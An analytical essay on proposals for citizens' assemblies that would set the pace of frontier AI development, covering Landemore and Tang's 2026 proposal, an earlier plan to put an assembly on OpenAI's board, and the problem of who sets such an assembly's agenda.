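In September 2026, *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) proposed a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of the labs and national governments. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, studies such assemblies. The proposal followed calls by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI to pace the development of the most powerful models.

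Landemore and Tang compare the AI race to a stag hunt, a game in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but each is tempted to leave and catch a hare. Labs and countries would all do better by slowing down together, but each will race if it expects the others to. To trust one another, they need a way to verify what the others are doing and a witness all sides believe. Evaluators brought in by the labs to judge them against the labs' own thresholds cannot reassure a rival government.

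An independent convener would take the choice of questions, participants and witnesses away from the labs. The labs would still have a veto, because an assembly cannot make a company or a government comply. An earlier proposal by Landemore and John Tasioulas, described by Democracy Without Borders, would have addressed the veto more directly by adding a worldwide citizens' assembly to OpenAI's appointed board, or replacing the board with one. Citizens would then have shared in the company's decisions, but the assembly would have been less independent of the company.

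A month before the September proposal, Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* had given the labs a large role. She wanted to begin with a worldwide consultation through their chatbots, because nobody else can reach so many people so quickly. Online deliberation between people would follow, then local and national assemblies, and finally a global assembly, which the United Nations would be the natural body to convene. She acknowledges that the models summarising people's answers are not neutral, and that even if several models checked one another, they would all belong to a few labs. The later stages could amend or replace the consultation's first draft, but that draft might influence them much as seed statements influence a Polis conversation.

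The Citizens' Track on AI is a campaign to make community assemblies and global citizen deliberation part of international AI governance. The organisation Connected by Data is its interim secretariat, and its supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. In July 2026 the campaign published recommendations for the United Nations' next Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and it scheduled workshops for that September to design a toolkit for community assemblies. If many assemblies adopt the toolkit, the people who design it will help set the agenda for all of them, so it matters that the workshops let others take part in the design.

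### Who would set the independent body's agenda?

An independent assembly also needs a question, and Landemore and Tang's is how fast frontier AI should develop. If members' preferences are single-peaked, the median member's favourite pace is a stable answer. An assembly that also decided who should own the most powerful systems and how to share the gains would face several issues and probably have no core. The narrow question is therefore harder to manipulate within the assembly, but it leaves decisions about ownership and the gains to somebody else.

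Beltoft and colleagues describe a more general difficulty, drawing on Jon Elster's work on constitutions. The people who design a participatory procedure decide who takes part and how to resolve disagreements before any participant can authorise them to. This is close to Riker's objection that rules are as open to dispute as policies. Organisers who are independent of the labs still face this difficulty, and experienced organisers often have connections with the labs. Landemore advised OpenAI's 2023 programme on democratic inputs, and Tang is a senior research fellow at CIP, Anthropic's partner in 2023.

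The problem is smaller when different people hold the different powers. Ostbelgien already separates choosing a topic from deliberating on it. Each assembly could also choose the question for the next one without knowing who will serve on it, which would make it harder to pick a question for its likely answer. Somebody would still have to call the first assembly and write its question, and the companies would still have to agree to act on the answer.
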